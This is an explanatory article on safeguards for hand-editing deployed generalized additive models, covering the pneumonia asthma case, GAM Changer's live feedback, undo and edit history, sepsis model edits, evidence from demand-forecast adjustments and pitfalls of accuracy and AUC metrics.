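# Safeguards for hand-editing deployed predictive models: live feedback, undo and edit records

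## What it means to edit a predictive model by hand, and what can go wrong

A predictive model is a formula or program that a computer has fitted to past cases to estimate outcomes for new ones, such as whether a patient will die of pneumonia or a borrower will repay a loan. Normally, fitting alone sets the model's numbers. A manual edit is a change that a person makes directly to those numbers, or to the model's rules, without refitting it to data. For example, if the predicted risk of sepsis dips for body temperatures between 103 and 104°F for no known medical reason, a physician can remove the dip by hand, and every later patient with a temperature in that range gets the higher score.

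Wang, Kale and colleagues interviewed seven data scientists from finance, healthcare and media for *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022). All seven had found patterns in their own models that contradicted what they knew about the subject. Two had to remove such patterns because lenders must explain their decisions to loan applicants, some of whom phone and want an explanation immediately. Most fixed their models indirectly, for instance by dropping a feature and retraining. One had built a pipeline that automatically smoothed the model's curves after training.

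Editing a deployed predictive model by hand can remove a dangerous error or introduce one.

### How a generalized additive model produces a risk

Editing by hand makes sense only where a person can see what each number does. Most of the work on it therefore concerns generalized additive models (GAMs), in which the score is a sum of separate functions, mostly one per input feature. For a model that estimates the probability $p$ of an outcome such as death, the formula is

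$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} f_j(x_j)$$

The $x_j$ are the patient's $k$ features (age, temperature, a history of asthma), $\beta_0$ is a constant, and $\sum$ means that the contributions of all the features are added up. Each $f_j$ is a shape function, the curve that gives one feature's contribution to the score at each of its values. Software usually cuts a continuous feature into intervals called bins and keeps the shape function constant within each one, so the curve is really a staircase. Each function therefore works as a lookup table, the term used in *Explainable Boosting Machine*, a documentation page for the open-source library InterpretML. The program finds the patient's bin for every feature, reads off the contributions and adds them up. The explainable boosting machine is the library's own kind of GAM. Many GAMs also contain a few pairwise terms, each a function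 of two features at once.

The left side of the formula is the log-odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and the natural logarithm of 0.25 is about −1.39. Log-odds can take any value, so the probability stays between 0 and 1 however large the sum of the contributions. The program converts a total score $s$ back to a probability using $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$.

Wang and colleagues found that asthma made a negative contribution in a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia, and they set it to 0. Suppose the contribution was −0.2, and the constant and all other contributions for one asthmatic patient add up to −2.0 (both figures are invented). Before the edit, the total is −2.2 and the predicted risk of death is $1/(1+e^{2.2})$, or 10.0%. After the edit, the total is −2.0 and the risk is 11.9%. If the hospital admits everyone with a predicted risk above 11%, it would admit this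 patient only after the edit.

The same edit changes the predicted probability by different amounts for different patients. An asthmatic patient whose other contributions add up to −4.0 goes from 1.5% to 1.8%, while one whose other contributions add up to zero goes from 45% to 50%. The edit multiplies the odds by the same factor, $e^{0.2}$ or about 1.22, for everyone with asthma.

Because a GAM only adds its terms together, an editor can change one shape function without changing the others. A GAM also has no hidden parts, so the editor can see exactly how the edit changes the formula, but the edit's effect on patients is harder to see.

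### The asthma case

In 2015, Rich Caruana and five co-authors described a model that estimated a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia and had learned that asthma lowers that risk. Physicians don't believe that asthma protects these patients. Doctors probably saw pneumonia patients with a history of asthma sooner and treated them more intensively, so fewer of them died. The records showed which patients had asthma and which died, but not why the two were connected.

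Wang and colleagues, including Caruana, returned to the same model in 2022. Its data covered 14,199 patients and 46 features. On the 30% of cases that the developers had held back for testing, it reached an AUC of 0.853. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. Given one patient who died and one who survived, a model with this score assigns the higher risk to the one who died about 85% of the time. That is a respectable score, and no one could have spotted the problem from it.

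Testing the model on held-back patients could not have revealed the error. Those patients came from the same records as the others, so the asthmatic patients among them had also had early treatment and done well, and a low predicted risk was correct for them. The error appears only when a hospital starts to use the model to decide whom to admit. Some asthmatic patients are then sent home because they look safe, and they lose the early treatment that had made them look safe. The dataset doesn't show what happens to them next, because none of the doctors in it were acting on the model's advice.

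Comparing the model with others may not help either, because methods that learn from the same records can all pick up the same mistake. A person found this one by looking at the curve.

A repair can lower a model's measured accuracy, and an editor who accepts only changes that improve accuracy would reject it. In the pneumonia model, the predicted risk also fell sharply for patients over 100, to about the level of people 30 years younger. This might have been noise from a handful of cases, or people who reach that age might really be hardier. The physicians had no robust evidence for the second explanation and feared that the model would lead to very old patients being denied care, so the team raised the risk to match that of slightly younger patients. Measured accuracy fell by 0.0004 on the 5,000 cases loaded into the tool, because the edited model now classed two survivors as likely to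 die.

### Editing, overriding and retraining

A clinician who distrusts an asthmatic patient's low score can override it by admitting the patient anyway. The override leaves the model unchanged, so the next asthmatic patient gets the same misleading score and depends on a clinician noticing the problem. A manual edit changes the score for every asthmatic patient from then on, including those whose scores nobody examines. This wider effect is the reason to edit the model, but it also means a bad edit does more harm than a bad override.

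Retraining means fitting the parameters to data again, usually after someone has changed the data, the features or the settings. The computer still sets the parameter values. One of the seven data scientists Wang and colleagues interviewed preferred retraining as more "objective". But retraining on the same hospital records with the same settings would bring back the asthma effect, because the effect is in the records.

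Developers can forbid a pattern during training, for example by requiring that risk never falls as age rises. InterpretML offers such constraints, but its developers recommend applying them after fitting instead. According to the reference page for the library's regression model, *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the algorithm may compensate for a constraint on one feature during fitting by using a correlated feature, so the forbidden pattern persists through that second feature. An edit after fitting cannot cause this because it changes nothing else in the model.

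Editing the asthma term leaves the other shape functions at the values fitted alongside the original term. If the model also had a feature for wheezing, and wheezing patients had likewise received early care, the wheezing curve would still be too low after the asthma edit. The editor would have to find that error separately.

### GAM Changer as a reference design

Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, the first interactive system for editing GAMs and the easiest baseline for comparing other designs. It runs in a web browser, where the user loads a trained GAM and a sample of labelled cases. The tool draws one shape function at a time, starting with the feature that matters most to the predictions. The user selects a stretch of the curve and clicks a button to change it, or drags the bins up and down directly.

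The main editing tools differ in how much of the original curve they keep. Suppose a user selects four neighbouring bins of equal width. Their scores are 0.10, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.60, and they hold 100, 50, 100 and 50 patients.

| Tool | Effect on the selected bins | Scores after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolate | Draws a straight line from the first bin to the last | 0.10, 0.27, 0.43, 0.60 |
| Make monotone (increasing) | Removes every fall with the least possible change | 0.10, 0.30, 0.30, 0.60 |
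| Align to the right | Gives all bins the score of the last one | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 |
| Delete | Sets all scores to zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The monotone tool uses isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing scores closest to the old ones. It does this by minimizing the sum of the squared changes, with each bin weighted by its number of patients. In the example, the only decrease is from 0.50 to 0.20, so the tool replaces both scores with their patient-weighted average, (50 × 0.50 + 100 × 0.20) / 150 = 0.30. The other two bins keep their scores.

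Choosing between editing tools can require medical knowledge. In a model of sepsis risk that the team built from the records of 26,564 children, the predicted risk rose and fell repeatedly as the breathing rate increased above normal. Interpolation would have removed these fluctuations, but it would also have erased a plateau where children with bronchiolitis or asthma tend to fall, who breathe fast but seldom need treatment for sepsis. The physician chose the monotone tool, which kept the plateau.

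The effect of a deletion depends on how the model's shape functions are centered. GAM Changer shifts each one so that its average contribution over the training data is zero. Setting asthma's contribution to zero therefore gives asthmatic patients the average risk, other things being equal, rather than treating asthma as harmless. Wang and colleagues call this edit conservative because the true risk of asthmatic patients is arguably above average, and they say further experiments should determine whether it needs adjusting.

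Around these tools the designers put three safeguards:

- Live feedback: after each edit the tool recomputes the model's performance and shows it to the editor, for all the loaded cases or for a chosen subgroup.
- Undo: the editor can reverse any edit, and redo it.
- Edit history: the tool stores every edit that the user commits as a saved copy of the model with a time and a message, and it makes the user review all edits before saving the result.

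### What an editor can use in 2026

GAM Changer has had little upkeep. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, recorded that the code had last changed on 3 October 2023. The owners had not archived the project, and five problem reports were open. Some of the reports are serious for anyone relying on the safeguards. In the service's list, *GitHub / interpretml/gam-changer issues and pull requests*, one user describes an empty metric panel, which would mean no live feedback. Another could not load a model whose features the library's monotone function had edited.

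Several of the older reports quote errors about missing model attributes. These errors probably occur because InterpretML kept changing and GAM Changer was not updated to match. InterpretML's release notes, in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*, record a large renaming of attributes in November 2022. A team that wants to use GAM Changer now will probably have to install an old version of InterpretML or repair the tool.

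InterpretML is still in active development. Version 0.7.7 came out on 14 March 2026, and the notes in NewReleases' *github interpretml/interpret v0.7.7* (2026) list no new editing functions. Its existing editing functions date from 2023. *Monotonize*, added in May, does the same job as GAM Changer's monotone tool, but over a feature's whole range. In August the developers added *scale*, which multiplies a term's contribution by a constant (zero removes its effect); *remove_terms* and *remove_features*, which delete parts of the model; *sweep*, which removes parts that no longer do anything; and *copy*.

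The reference page lists no function for interpolating or aligning a stretch of a curve, so a programmer who wants to flatten a dip has to overwrite the stored scores. It also lists no undo, edit log or live metrics. The editing functions change the model in place, so the earlier version is lost unless the programmer called *copy* first.

*Monotonize* adjusts a single term and leaves pairwise terms unchanged, so a model whose age curve rises steadily can still predict lower risk for some older patients through a term that combines age with another feature. The developers advise excluding pairwise terms that include a feature from any model that must be monotone in that feature. *Scale* does not change the constant $\beta_0$, so using it to remove a term can shift the model's average prediction. *Monotonize* preserves that average by default.

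The library's own tutorial, InterpretML's *Interpretable Classification*, shows how casually a person can make such an edit. It trains a model to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year and then, in one line of code, forces the contribution of age to increase. The tutorial gives no reason for the change. It measures performance only afterwards, so a reader cannot tell how the edit affected it. This is fine for demonstrating the function, but people who copy the tutorial may repeat these omissions.

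### Three hazards that the safeguards leave open

Wang and colleagues write that their safeguards "do not guarantee to prevent users from overfitting the model", from building harmful bias into it or from manipulating its predictions maliciously. These three hazards need separate treatment, because a check that catches one can miss the other two.

A model is overfitted when it matches chance patterns in the available data, so that it performs better on that data than on new cases. Automatic training is the usual cause, but a person editing a model by hand can also cause it. A tool computes live feedback on a set of labelled cases, called the validation data. An editor who tries thirty small changes and keeps those that slightly raise accuracy is fitting the model to those cases, and some of the gains will be due to chance.

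The standard protection is a sealed test set, a group of labelled cases that the editor never sees and that are used only to judge the finished model. GAM Changer does not enforce one. The tool accepts part of the training data as validation data, and in both medical examples the team loaded 5,000 random training cases. The sample code in the tool's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, loads the test set as the feedback sample. Anyone who follows it can watch the test score while editing, so the test set is no longer sealed.

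An edit can introduce harmful bias without referring to any group. The change to the risk of patients over 100 affected 28 of the loaded cases, disproportionately women, because women live longer. That edit raised the predicted risk, which made care more likely. A similar edit that lowered risk scores at high ages would take care away from more women than men. GAM Changer can display the imbalance, but the editor has to look at the display and judge whether the imbalance is acceptable.

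The three safeguards are least suited to preventing malicious manipulation, because they are designed for an editor who wants to know about mistakes. One of the finance professionals in the 2022 study warned, "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". A lender's employee could lower the scores of applicants the company would rather not serve and describe the edit as smoothing. If the edit affects only a few bins, overall accuracy will hardly change. Undo doesn't help when the only person who can see the edit is the one who wanted it. The history keeps the altered scores, but GAM Changer lets the editor rewrite the message that explains them, so a false explanation can remain in the record until someone else compares it with the scores.

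## Deciding whether to edit, retrain or leave the model alone

When a curve looks wrong, a team can edit it, leave it alone, collect or repair data, retrain the model with a constraint, or drop the feature. The right choice depends on why the curve has that shape, which a plot alone rarely shows.

### Experts and data can both be wrong

Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) compared clinical opinion with hospital records in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*. They derived 126 rules from the records of 24,508 intensive care patients. Each rule picks out a group of patients by age, heart rate and similar measurements. Fifteen clinicians rated each group's risk of dying relative to all the patients, without seeing the actual death rates. Their ratings mostly agreed with the records, and the researchers looked into the rules where the two differed most.

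Sometimes the clinicians were wrong. They overestimated the risk for patients over 80 who were otherwise in fairly good condition, and they underestimated the risk from high blood urea. In such cases it is best to leave the curve as it is.

In other cases the records were misleading. Staff can't test the responsiveness of a patient on a breathing tube, and the database gave these patients the lowest possible score, which normally indicates a deep coma. Of the 6,493 patients with a tube, 19% died, against 28% of the 1,236 patients who had low scores and no tube. Very low responsiveness therefore looked less dangerous in the data than doctors believe it is. An editor could have raised the curve to match medical opinion, but that would have overstated the risk for thousands of patients with tubes. It would have been better to add data on which patients had a tube, which the researchers recovered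 from a later release of the database. A measure of blood oxygen caused a similar problem. It was missing for 54% of patients, nearly all of them without a tube, so having a measured value was a sign that a patient had a tube.

Gennatas and colleagues then rebuilt the model without the rules that the clinicians disputed most. The new model did worse on held-back patients from the same records, but better on a recoded version of those records and on patients from the following four years. Expert knowledge helped where conditions had changed, but an ordinary test set would not have shown the benefit, much as in the asthma case. Performance fell, however, when the researchers cut too many rules and kept only the 53 with the closest agreement.

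### Retraining with a constraint, or dropping the feature

When a team retrains with a monotonicity constraint, a person chooses whether the curve rises or falls, and the program still fits the curve's values to the data. The program also refits the other curves, which helps when they need to adjust but can let a correlated feature bring back the pattern the constraint forbids.

*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) describes a compromise in which the user requests a shape for a curve and an optimization program looks for a good match among models that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. When the researchers required a monotone blood-pressure curve in a diabetes model, the other curves changed only slightly. In another trial, they requested a specific, hypothetical curve, and the program returned a blend of the old curve and the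 requested one. The method usefully limits the effect of requests based on a hunch. It would help less with the asthma problem, because a model that must fit misleading records closely will keep part of the error.

Retraining also involves human judgment. One data scientist interviewed by Wang and colleagues trained several models with different settings, then picked an accurate one that had the trends he or she expected, which was a less direct way of choosing the curve.

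Dropping the feature is the crudest option and the easiest to explain. At one finance company in the same study, a legal compliance team inspects the model's behavior and decides which features stay. But dropping a feature removes the sound parts of its curve along with the bad part. Temperature was the most important feature in the pediatric sepsis model, so it would be a mistake to drop it because of one dip in its curve.

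Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) tried removal on a larger scale in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*. Their model estimated whether patients leaving intensive care in Münster, Germany, would return or die within three days. Two senior physicians and the model's developer reviewed its 85 curves in four hours and removed 18. Five of the removed curves were for a blood-clotting test. The team noticed from the distribution of values that the hospital had changed how it measured this in 2019, so the older results no longer applied. Reasons like this are the best kind for editing a model because anyone can check them.

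Most of the removals had weaker grounds, most commonly that the team couldn't interpret the curve. Team members also tended to invent explanations without clear evidence, and Hegselmann and colleagues expect that another team would have made different choices about what to remove.

The AUC on held-back patients rose from 0.646 to 0.680, which Hegselmann and colleagues take as a sign that the model generalizes better. But the 18 removed terms included all five of the model's two-feature terms, and the AUC had been 0.681 before the developers added those. Removing the other 13 terms, all single-feature curves, therefore made almost no difference. On a second measure, better suited to rare outcomes, removing those 13 curves lowered the score from 0.130 to 0.119, a gap small enough to be chance. The clinicians may still have made the model safer, but these figures can't show that.

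A manual edit makes most sense when only one stretch of a curve is wrong, the editor knows why, and retraining on the same records would bring the pattern back.

### The sepsis edits

The sepsis model that Wang and colleagues edited uses seven measurements and 83 keywords from the description of why the child came to hospital. A physician trained it to predict whether a child would receive treatment for sepsis, so it learned which children doctors treated, which isn't quite the same as which children had sepsis. Its AUC on held-out cases was 0.865. The physician made every edit while discussing it with three researchers on a video call. In the table, breathing rate and blood pressure are differences from the normal value for the child's age.

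| Feature and range | Pattern in the curve | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, about 96°F | Peak in risk | Straight line from 95 to 96.5°F |
| Temperature, 103–104°F | Dip | Flatten |
| Temperature, 104–105.5°F | Several small dips | Make monotone |
| Breathing rate, below −21 | Risk falls | Flatten |
| Breathing rate, 7 to 40 | Risk fluctuates | Make monotone |
| Systolic blood pressure, below −15 | Risk falls | Raise to the score at the peak |
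| Systolic blood pressure, 60 to 80 | Risk fluctuates | Straight line |
| Systolic blood pressure, above 95 | Sudden rise | Leave |

A low temperature can mean that the circulation is failing, so the model was right to give cold children a higher risk. But the team knew of no reason why 96°F should be more dangerous than 95°F. On the fever side, a plateau from 100 to 104°F was plausible because many children get fever-reducing drugs. The team suspected that the dip at 103–104°F arose because doctors waited to see whether those drugs worked, which delayed any sepsis treatment until after the period that the model covers. Leaving the dip would have made these children look healthier than they were. The physician feared looking back after a death and finding that the child had fallen into one of the dips.

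The team also left the lowest point of the breathing curve alone, although it looked odd at about five breaths a minute below the supposed norm. The range usually given for adults is 12 to 20 breaths a minute, but healthy adults actually take 12 to 15, so the model was probably more realistic than the norm. For fast breathing, the team rejected a straight line in order to keep the plateau for children with asthma and bronchiolitis.

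Blood pressure was the hardest case. Predicted risk peaked at 15 points below normal and then fell as pressure dropped further, although very low pressure is a warning sign of sepsis. Of the 5,000 cases loaded into the tool, 118 lay between −20 and −10 and only 19 below −20, where most readings were probably errors. The team gave every reading below −15 the same score, 0.38, rather than making the risk keep rising as pressure fell. That score multiplies the odds by about 1.46 compared with a contribution of zero. The change will cause some false alarms over faulty readings, which the physician accepted because missing a case of sepsis is worse. The team left the jump at very high pressures for the same reason.

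The preference for false alarms applies to sepsis, not to medicine in general. Wang and colleagues say they would edit a prostate cancer model differently, because false alarms do more harm in prostate cancer screening. The preference also doesn't explain every sepsis edit, since removing the peak at 96°F lowered some children's scores.

There is also a risk of counting the preference twice. Suppose a missed case costs $C_m$ and a false alarm costs $C_f$. An alarm is worthwhile when the probability $p$ of sepsis satisfies

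$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If missing a case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should raise the alarm at any risk above 5%. That low threshold already accepts more false alarms for every child to miss fewer cases. Raising part of a curve for the same reason repeats that adjustment for the children in that part. A better argument for the blood-pressure edit is that the model's risk estimate for these children was probably too low.

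### Seven data scientists and one curve

The sepsis team had a physician to settle disputes. To see how other people would use the tool, Wang and colleagues gave it to the seven data scientists they interviewed. They had recruited the seven through the InterpretML project's online issue board. All had built GAMs at work, and four worked in finance. Each took part in a one-hour video session for a $25 gift card. After an eight-minute tutorial, they thought aloud while editing a model that predicted whether loan applicants would repay. They had a list of suggested tasks but could edit as they saw fit.

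On a seven-point scale, the seven participants gave the tool an average of 6.14 for ease of use and 5.86 for being easy to understand, and all of them gave it the top mark for enjoyment. The study didn't measure whether anyone's edits improved the model.

Participants disagreed about one suggested task, which was to raise the loan model's scores for applicants with the lowest ratios of debt to income. In the original model, the score rose as the ratio went from 0 to 3%, stayed level until 8%, and then fell. Five of the seven said this pattern made sense, because people with almost no debt may have little experience of repaying loans. Two of those five still raised the score, making the same edit for different reasons. One wanted a monotone relationship and argued that other features, such as the number of open accounts, would account for inexperience. The other said, "We do not want a model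 to punish people with no debt". A third was uncomfortable with the edit and would have asked finance experts first. A fourth kept the trend and only smoothed small bumps that looked like overfitting.

The edited curve looks the same for either reason, but the first is a claim about the model and the second is a policy about whom to reward. A lender could test the first by checking whether inexperienced applicants with low debt still get accurate scores after the edit.

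The seven participants show that competent users can disagree about whether to edit a curve and why, but they are too few to show how common such disagreement is. All seven had seen counterintuitive patterns in their own models, but even with a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true share of about two thirds. This sample was far from random, since people who follow the issue board of a GAM library and volunteer to test an editor for it probably like the idea of editing. The task list also prompted some of the edits, so the two people who raised the score might not have thought to do so themselves.

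### What happens when people adjust forecasts

Evidence on whether human corrections improve predictions comes mostly from companies that forecast demand. A program predicts next month's sales of a product, and a planner may change the figure. Planners change the prediction, not the model, so this evidence applies only indirectly to hand-editing a model. But there is a lot of it, and both the original and changed forecasts can be compared with actual sales.

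*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of them, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help, but small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones. The next table gives figures for those three companies, all manufacturers, from an earlier working paper on the same data, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006). An error is the gap between forecast and actual sales, as a percentage of actual sales.

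| Direction | Right direction, smaller adjustments | Right direction, larger adjustments | Mean error, before and after | Median error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 55% | 74% | 29.1%, 39.6% | 20.2%, 17.6% |
| Downward | 63% | 79% | 46.9%, 26.6% | 20.7%, 15.7% |

The smaller upward adjustments were barely better than chance. For upward adjustments overall, the typical error shrank but the mean error grew, because some went badly wrong. The mean is unreliable here, however, because percentage errors become very large when actual sales are low, as Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas (2010) warn in *Measuring the Accuracy of Judgmental Adjustments to SKU-level Demand Forecasts*. If a shop sells 5 units after a forecast of 20, the error is 300%. The percentages for direction don't have this problem.

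Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, attribute the effect of a change's size to what the planners knew. A big change takes courage, so planners tend to make one only when they have solid information, such as a coming promotion. Many small changes were tweaks, or responses to random movements that someone thought they could explain. Fildes and Goodwin attribute the poor record of upward changes to optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encouraged.

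At the fourth company, a retailer, upward adjustments raised the mean error from 32% to 65%. But Fildes and Goodwin found that the planners were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, not the most likely sales, though they still called the result a forecast. The sepsis edits carry a similar danger, because a score that a physician raises for safety will mislead a colleague who reads it as a plain probability.

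People also adjust forecasts for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), which reviews earlier field studies, describes managers who fitted noise and made changes because colleagues wanted smooth-looking forecasts. People may smooth a shape function for the same reasons. The review also covers evidence in favor of human judgment. In five companies that Blattberg and Hoch studied in 1990, managers' forecasts explained on average 25% of the variation that the statistical model had missed.

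Newer studies are less favorable to the planners. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalyzed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products, and planners showed little sign of making good use of information the program lacked. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examined 30 million AI-generated forecasts at a large European retailer. On average, the planners' changes did not improve accuracy. Large upward changes were common and often inaccurate, while large downward ones were rarer and generally better.

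People may also judge a system more harshly if they think of it as AI. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a retailer that was switching to an AI forecasting system. Planners reacted more strongly to the AI system's errors than to a traditional model's, even when the two performed equally well.

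Results also differ with the stage at which people intervene. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* reports that when merchants at a car-parts retailer overrode an automated tool's decisions, profit fell by 5.77%, although it rose for products in their growth stage. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) studied merchants at a spare-parts chain who could change the forecasts fed into an inventory program. Profit rose by 4.92% on average compared with full automation. A manual edit is more like changing an input, because the model still does the rest of the calculation, but this is only an analogy, and the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

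Large forecast adjustments did well because planners mostly made them when they knew about a specific event. A large change to a shape function is no sign that the editor knows anything, so the finding about size does not carry over to models. A bad adjustment also spoils only one forecast and is visible in the sales figures within weeks, whereas a bad edit affects every later case in its range, and treatment may prevent the outcome that would have revealed the error.

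### Four questions before touching the model

An editor can guard against the commonest mistakes by writing down answers to four questions before making any change.

1. What produced the pattern? The answer should be a mechanism that someone else can check, like the changed clotting test in Münster. "It looks odd" is not a mechanism. If the cause is a recording error, the team should repair the data. If nobody can name a cause, it should leave the curve alone or collect more data, unless waiting is clearly more dangerous.

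2. How many cases lie behind it? Suppose the true rate of an outcome is 20%. In a bin with 20 cases, chance alone will often put the observed rate anywhere from 5% to 35%. With 500 cases the range narrows to roughly 16% to 24%. The editor should count cases in the full training data, since a tool may load only a sample. The 19 children with very low blood pressure probably correspond to about 80 in the data that shaped the curve.

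3. Which error does the edit risk? Raising a sepsis score risks false alarms, and lowering it risks missed cases. The editor should say which patients would bear the cost, and check that the alarm threshold doesn't already allow for it.

4. What result would show that the edit was wrong? For the dip at 103–104°F, the team could count sepsis treatments over a longer period after each child's arrival. If delayed treatment caused the dip, it should shrink. If it doesn't, the explanation was wrong and the edit needs another justification. Some edits have no such test. No repayment figures could refute the data scientist who didn't want to punish people for having no debt, so a lender should treat that edit as a policy decision and have someone with authority over lending policy make it.

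## Reading live performance feedback while editing

GAM Changer's live feedback panel updates without noticeable delay in a laptop browser for up to 5,000 cases. Wang and colleagues intended it to help editors catch accidents, such as an edit that wrecks the model's predictions or affects one subgroup much more than others. It is much less useful for judging whether a deliberate correction was right.

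### What the tool recalculates

In a GAM, an edit changes the score of a case only if the case lies in an edited bin. Suppose an editor raises the age curve by 0.4 for everyone over 100. The recalculation then amounts to four steps:

1. Find the loaded patients over 100 and add 0.4 to their total scores.
2. Convert each new score to a probability. A patient whose score goes from −0.3 to 0.1 goes from 43% to 52%, and one whose score goes from −2.0 to −1.6 goes from 12% to 17%.
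3. Compare each probability with a threshold, usually 50%. The patient at 52% now counts as likely to die, while the patient at 17% still counts as likely to survive.
4. Compare the predictions with the recorded outcomes and update the performance figures.

For a model with two possible outcomes, the panel shows four things.

| Figure | What it measures | What it takes to change it |
|---|---|---|
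| Confusion matrix | Numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, missed deaths and correctly classed survivors | A patient crosses the threshold |
| Accuracy | Share of all patients classed correctly | A patient crosses the threshold |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the share of deaths classed correctly and the share of survivors classed correctly | A patient crosses the threshold |
| AUC | Share of pairs, one death and one survivor, in which the patient who died has the higher risk | A patient moves past someone with the opposite outcome |

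Balanced accuracy gives more weight to errors on the rarer outcome. Suppose 500 of 5,000 patients died. Two new false alarms would lower accuracy by 0.0004, and so would two new missed deaths. But the false alarms would lower balanced accuracy by about 0.0002, while the missed deaths would lower it by 0.002, nine times as much.

For models that predict a quantity, such as a house price, the tool shows three measures of error. Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors. Root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight. Mean absolute percentage error is the average size of the errors when each is expressed as a percentage of the true value.

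The same edit can improve one of these three measures, worsen another and leave the third unchanged. Suppose a model is off by 20,000 dollars on both a 100,000-dollar house and a 400,000-dollar house, and an edit changes the errors to 10,000 and 30,000 dollars respectively. The mean absolute error stays at 20,000 dollars, the root mean squared error rises to about 22,400 dollars, and the percentage error falls from 12.5% to 8.75%.

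The editor also chooses which cases the figures cover. GAM Changer calls this choice the scope and offers three:

- Global scope: all loaded cases.
- Selected scope: the cases in the stretch of the curve that the editor has selected.
- Slice scope: the cases that share one value of a categorical feature, such as all women.

For each figure, the tool compares the current model with the original and with the model after the previous edit. The comparison with the original matters more in a long session, because ten edits that each reduce performance very slightly can together reduce it noticeably.

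The scope can determine whether a metric changes at all. The asthma edit raises the log-odds of every asthmatic patient by the same amount, so their order relative to each other does not change. The AUC within this group stays the same, however large the edit. The AUC over all cases can change because asthmatic patients move above some patients without asthma.

### The edit for patients over 100

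The pneumonia edit for patients over 100 shows how different the same change can look in two scopes. It created two false alarms among the 28 affected patients, out of 5,000 loaded. The fall in accuracy was

$$\frac{2}{5000} = 0.0004 \text{ over all cases, and } \frac{2}{28} \approx 0.071 \text{ in the edited region.}$$

People are far more likely to notice a rise of 7 percentage points in the error rate of the affected patients than a drop of 0.04 points.

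The 28 patients make up only 0.56% of the loaded cases, so even an edit that turned 28 correct predictions into errors would have lowered overall accuracy by just 0.56 points. Much larger changes to a model can also have little effect on an overall figure. Removing 13 entire curves from the intensive care model of Hegselmann and colleagues changed its AUC by only 0.001, far less than the standard deviation of about 0.025 across five time-based splits of the data. An editor who watches only the overall figure will therefore conclude that almost every local edit is harmless.

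The local figure is easy to see but unreliable. For 2 errors among 28 patients, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 23.5%, so the edit might make the prediction wrong for anywhere from about one in a hundred patients of this age to almost one in four.

The edit might even do no net damage. Raising the scores could also have corrected some errors, by moving patients from below the threshold to above it who went on to die, though this happened to none of the 28. Even if the edit corrects as many predictions as it spoils in the long run, both changes will be for the worse a quarter of the time in samples where only two predictions change. The 7-point rise is therefore a good reason to look at these patients, but only weak grounds for rejecting the edit.

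Loading all of the training data would help only a little. The 5,000 cases were about half of it, so the group would grow to roughly 56 patients. If the edit produced four new errors among them, the interval would still run from 2% to 17%. The program had also fitted the original curve to this data, which gave that curve an advantage over any edited version.

With so few patients, a physician could learn more from the two survivors' records than from a percentage. The physician could check whether these patients were in little danger or whether intensive treatment saved them. If treatment saved them, the higher risk score may have been right.

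### Accuracy and the decision the model supports

The edit also raised the predicted risk of the other 26 patients over 100, but none of them crossed the threshold, so these increases did not affect accuracy. Such increases can still affect decisions if the hospital uses a different threshold from the tool. The asthma edit could get a patient admitted at a hospital with an 11% threshold, but a confusion matrix with a 50% threshold would show no change. The editor should therefore find out which threshold the tool uses and, if possible, set it to match the hospital's.

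Even with the right threshold, accuracy can rise after a bad edit, because it weights false alarms and missed cases equally. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) examined 32 performance measures in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They call a measure improper if a wrong model can be expected to score better on it than the correct one, and they find that accuracy is improper at clinically relevant thresholds other than 50% or the overall rate of the disease.

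Suppose 100 patients each have a 20% risk of a disease, and doctors act on any risk above 10%. A correct model flags all 100. Twenty have the disease and 80 do not, so its accuracy is 20%. If an editor wrongly lowers the predicted risk to 5%, the model flags nobody and misses all 20 cases, but its accuracy rises to 80%.

Net benefit avoids this trap by counting the costs that the threshold implies. If $t$ is the threshold and $N$ the number of patients, then

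$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{correct alarms}}{N} - \frac{\text{false alarms}}{N} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

At a threshold of 10%, the last fraction is 1/9, which means the doctors accept up to nine false alarms for each case they find. The correct model has a net benefit of 0.20 − 0.80/9, or about 0.11, which falls to zero after the bad edit.

AUC has a different limitation because it depends only on the order of patients' predicted risks. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. The model had an AUC of 0.91 in a study of 894 women, and doctors often use a threshold of 10% when choosing between more and less extensive surgery. Dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the threshold. In a GAM, an editor could do similar damage by lowering the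 constant $\beta_0$, which would reduce every patient's predicted risk without changing the AUC.

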